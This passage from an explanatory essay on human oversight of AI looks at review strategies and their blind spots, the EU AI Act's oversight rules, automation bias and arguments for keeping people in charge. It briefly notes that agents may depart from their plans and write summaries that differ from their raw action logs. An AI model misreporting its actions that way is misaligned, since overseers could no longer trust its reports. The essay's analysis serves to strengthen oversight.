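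If they choose the 200 riskiest changes, the result depends on how well they judge risk. If those changes contain 12 of the 20 defects, the reviewers find nine or ten. To match the six they would find by skimming everything, the 200 changes have to contain at least 38% of the defects. The other 800 changes go out unread, so if the reviewers misjudged the risk, they would not learn of it. Spending a tenth of their time on a random sample of the unread changes would help them find out.

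Reviewing an agent's plan takes less time than reviewing every step, and can often show that the agent has misunderstood the task. But the agent may not follow the plan, or may carry out a good plan badly. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw log of their actions. Software could do this for every task.

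A team could also have two AI systems check each change and ask a person to decide only when the systems disagree. This focuses the person's attention on doubtful cases, but the person never sees errors that both systems accept. In the example with shared blind spots, those would be 31% of all errors.

| Approach | What it does well | What it leaves unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving every action | Gives a person a chance to stop each one | Plausible errors, and anything a tired reviewer skims |
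| Random sampling | Measures the error rate, including for unexpected kinds of error | Most individual errors |
| Reviewing plans | Exposes misunderstood goals early | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and departures from it |
| Reviewing high-stakes cases | Allows more time where an error would do most harm | Errors in cases wrongly classed as routine, and small errors that add up |
| Reviewing disputed cases | Uses disagreement as a sign of error | Errors that all the checkers accept |

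These approaches work better together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing overall results when approving a system, monitoring it for exceptions while it runs, and having a person approve individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. It notes that people who monitor for exceptions need a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. On the software team, a person might approve every change to live customer data, while automated tests cover the rest and reviewers read a random sample.

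*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, is more pessimistic. It argues that when a general-purpose AI system automates a person's analysis, an organisation can't both save the time the analysis took and have someone properly check the output. That is true when checking an answer requires redoing the work, as when a reviewer must read every document to notice an omission from a summary. But checking is sometimes much faster than doing the work. A physician can compare one drug with one line of a chart in seconds, and Lean can check a proof that took months to find. An organisation should therefore measure how long a proper check takes before it counts on saving time.

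### What European law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which the law calls automation bias.

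These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. For AI in products under EU safety legislation (Annex I), they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

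Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. The Act requires deployers to assign competent, trained overseers but doesn't mention automation bias in that duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty should cover automation bias.

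Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A single wrong approval can't show that a reviewer was biased, and in many cases, such as whether a hiring system is fair, people disagree about the right answer. They think courts will have to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records, including how quickly reviewers decided. Providers may try to comply by simply issuing a warning, although Laux and Ruschemeier read the law as requiring measures that work. The earlier evidence on warnings suggests awareness alone would achieve little. Planted errors would give a court better evidence, because the right answers are known in advance.

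For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. This stops the second person from following the first, but their mistakes still aren't independent, because a stranger who closely resembles the suspect may fool both. National or EU lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

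### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Green also found that, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, create a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

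The miss rates in earlier sections support Green's first point, though reviewers who catch a third of errors prevent some harm. Whether the false sense of security outweighs that benefit depends on what an agency would have done without the reviewer. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 6% of cases, and an agency adopts it only because a clerk will check every decision. If the clerk catches a third of the errors, 4% of the final decisions are wrong. If clerks working alone had been wrong in 3% of cases, adopting the algorithm on the promise of review has increased the agency's errors. If they had been wrong in 8%, the algorithm alone would have reduced errors, and the review reduces them further.

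Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can measure its reviewers' catch rate, unlike a person affected by the decision. Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that the White House's policy framework for AI and new US state bills also rely on human review, so the same problem arises there.

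### Reasons to keep people in charge

Mitchell and colleagues add a longer-term worry to Green's, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise a capable system practise the underlying work less and gradually lose the skills needed to notice its failures. Reviewers would then miss more errors each year, even if the system stayed the same. Evidence for this decline in users of AI agents is still thin. It includes users' own reports and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds.

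They still favor human oversight of AI, and they want developers and employers to support reviewers with breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular practice at the task without AI. They also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the output is approved. They cite research supporting many of these measures but have not tested them together.

Other arguments for human oversight depend less on catching errors. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three aims of oversight: correcting bias and error, keeping someone accountable, and bringing empathy and context to decisions. In its example, a teacher learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home and extends a deadline. An AI grader could have marked every exam correctly and still treated the student unfairly. The paper concludes that the AI Act only partly achieves these aims.

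An AI system can't be sued or punished, so someone has to answer for its errors. This argument from accountability is persuasive only if the accountable person could have prevented the harm. If a clinic gives a physician 30 seconds per draft and the physician misses two thirds of the errors, punishing the physician for each miss won't make patients much safer. The clinic decides how many drafts to send, how long each review may take and whether the medication list appears on the screen, so it should bear most of the responsibility. The physician should still answer for ignoring a clear warning.

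The right to contest a decision, by contrast, can work well even when routine review does not. Suppose 10 of 1,000 benefit decisions are wrongful refusals. If half of those 10 people complain, along with 2% of everyone else, an official receives about 25 complaints, of which five are justified. The base rate of errors is then 20% among complaints, instead of 1% among all decisions, and each complaint comes with information that the original reviewer lacked. But the official must have the time and authority to change the decision. Complaints also can't reveal errors in people's favour, or errors that the people affected never notice, as when a patient doesn't know that the painkiller is dangerous.

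People also have to make the value judgements behind any review system, such as how many false alarms to accept to prevent one miss. Measuring catch rates can't settle that, and whoever decides should be able to explain the choice to the patients who bear the risk. A clinic's leaders can make that decision once and revise it as evidence comes in, without reading every draft. They can also decide in advance what measured error rate would make them switch the system off.
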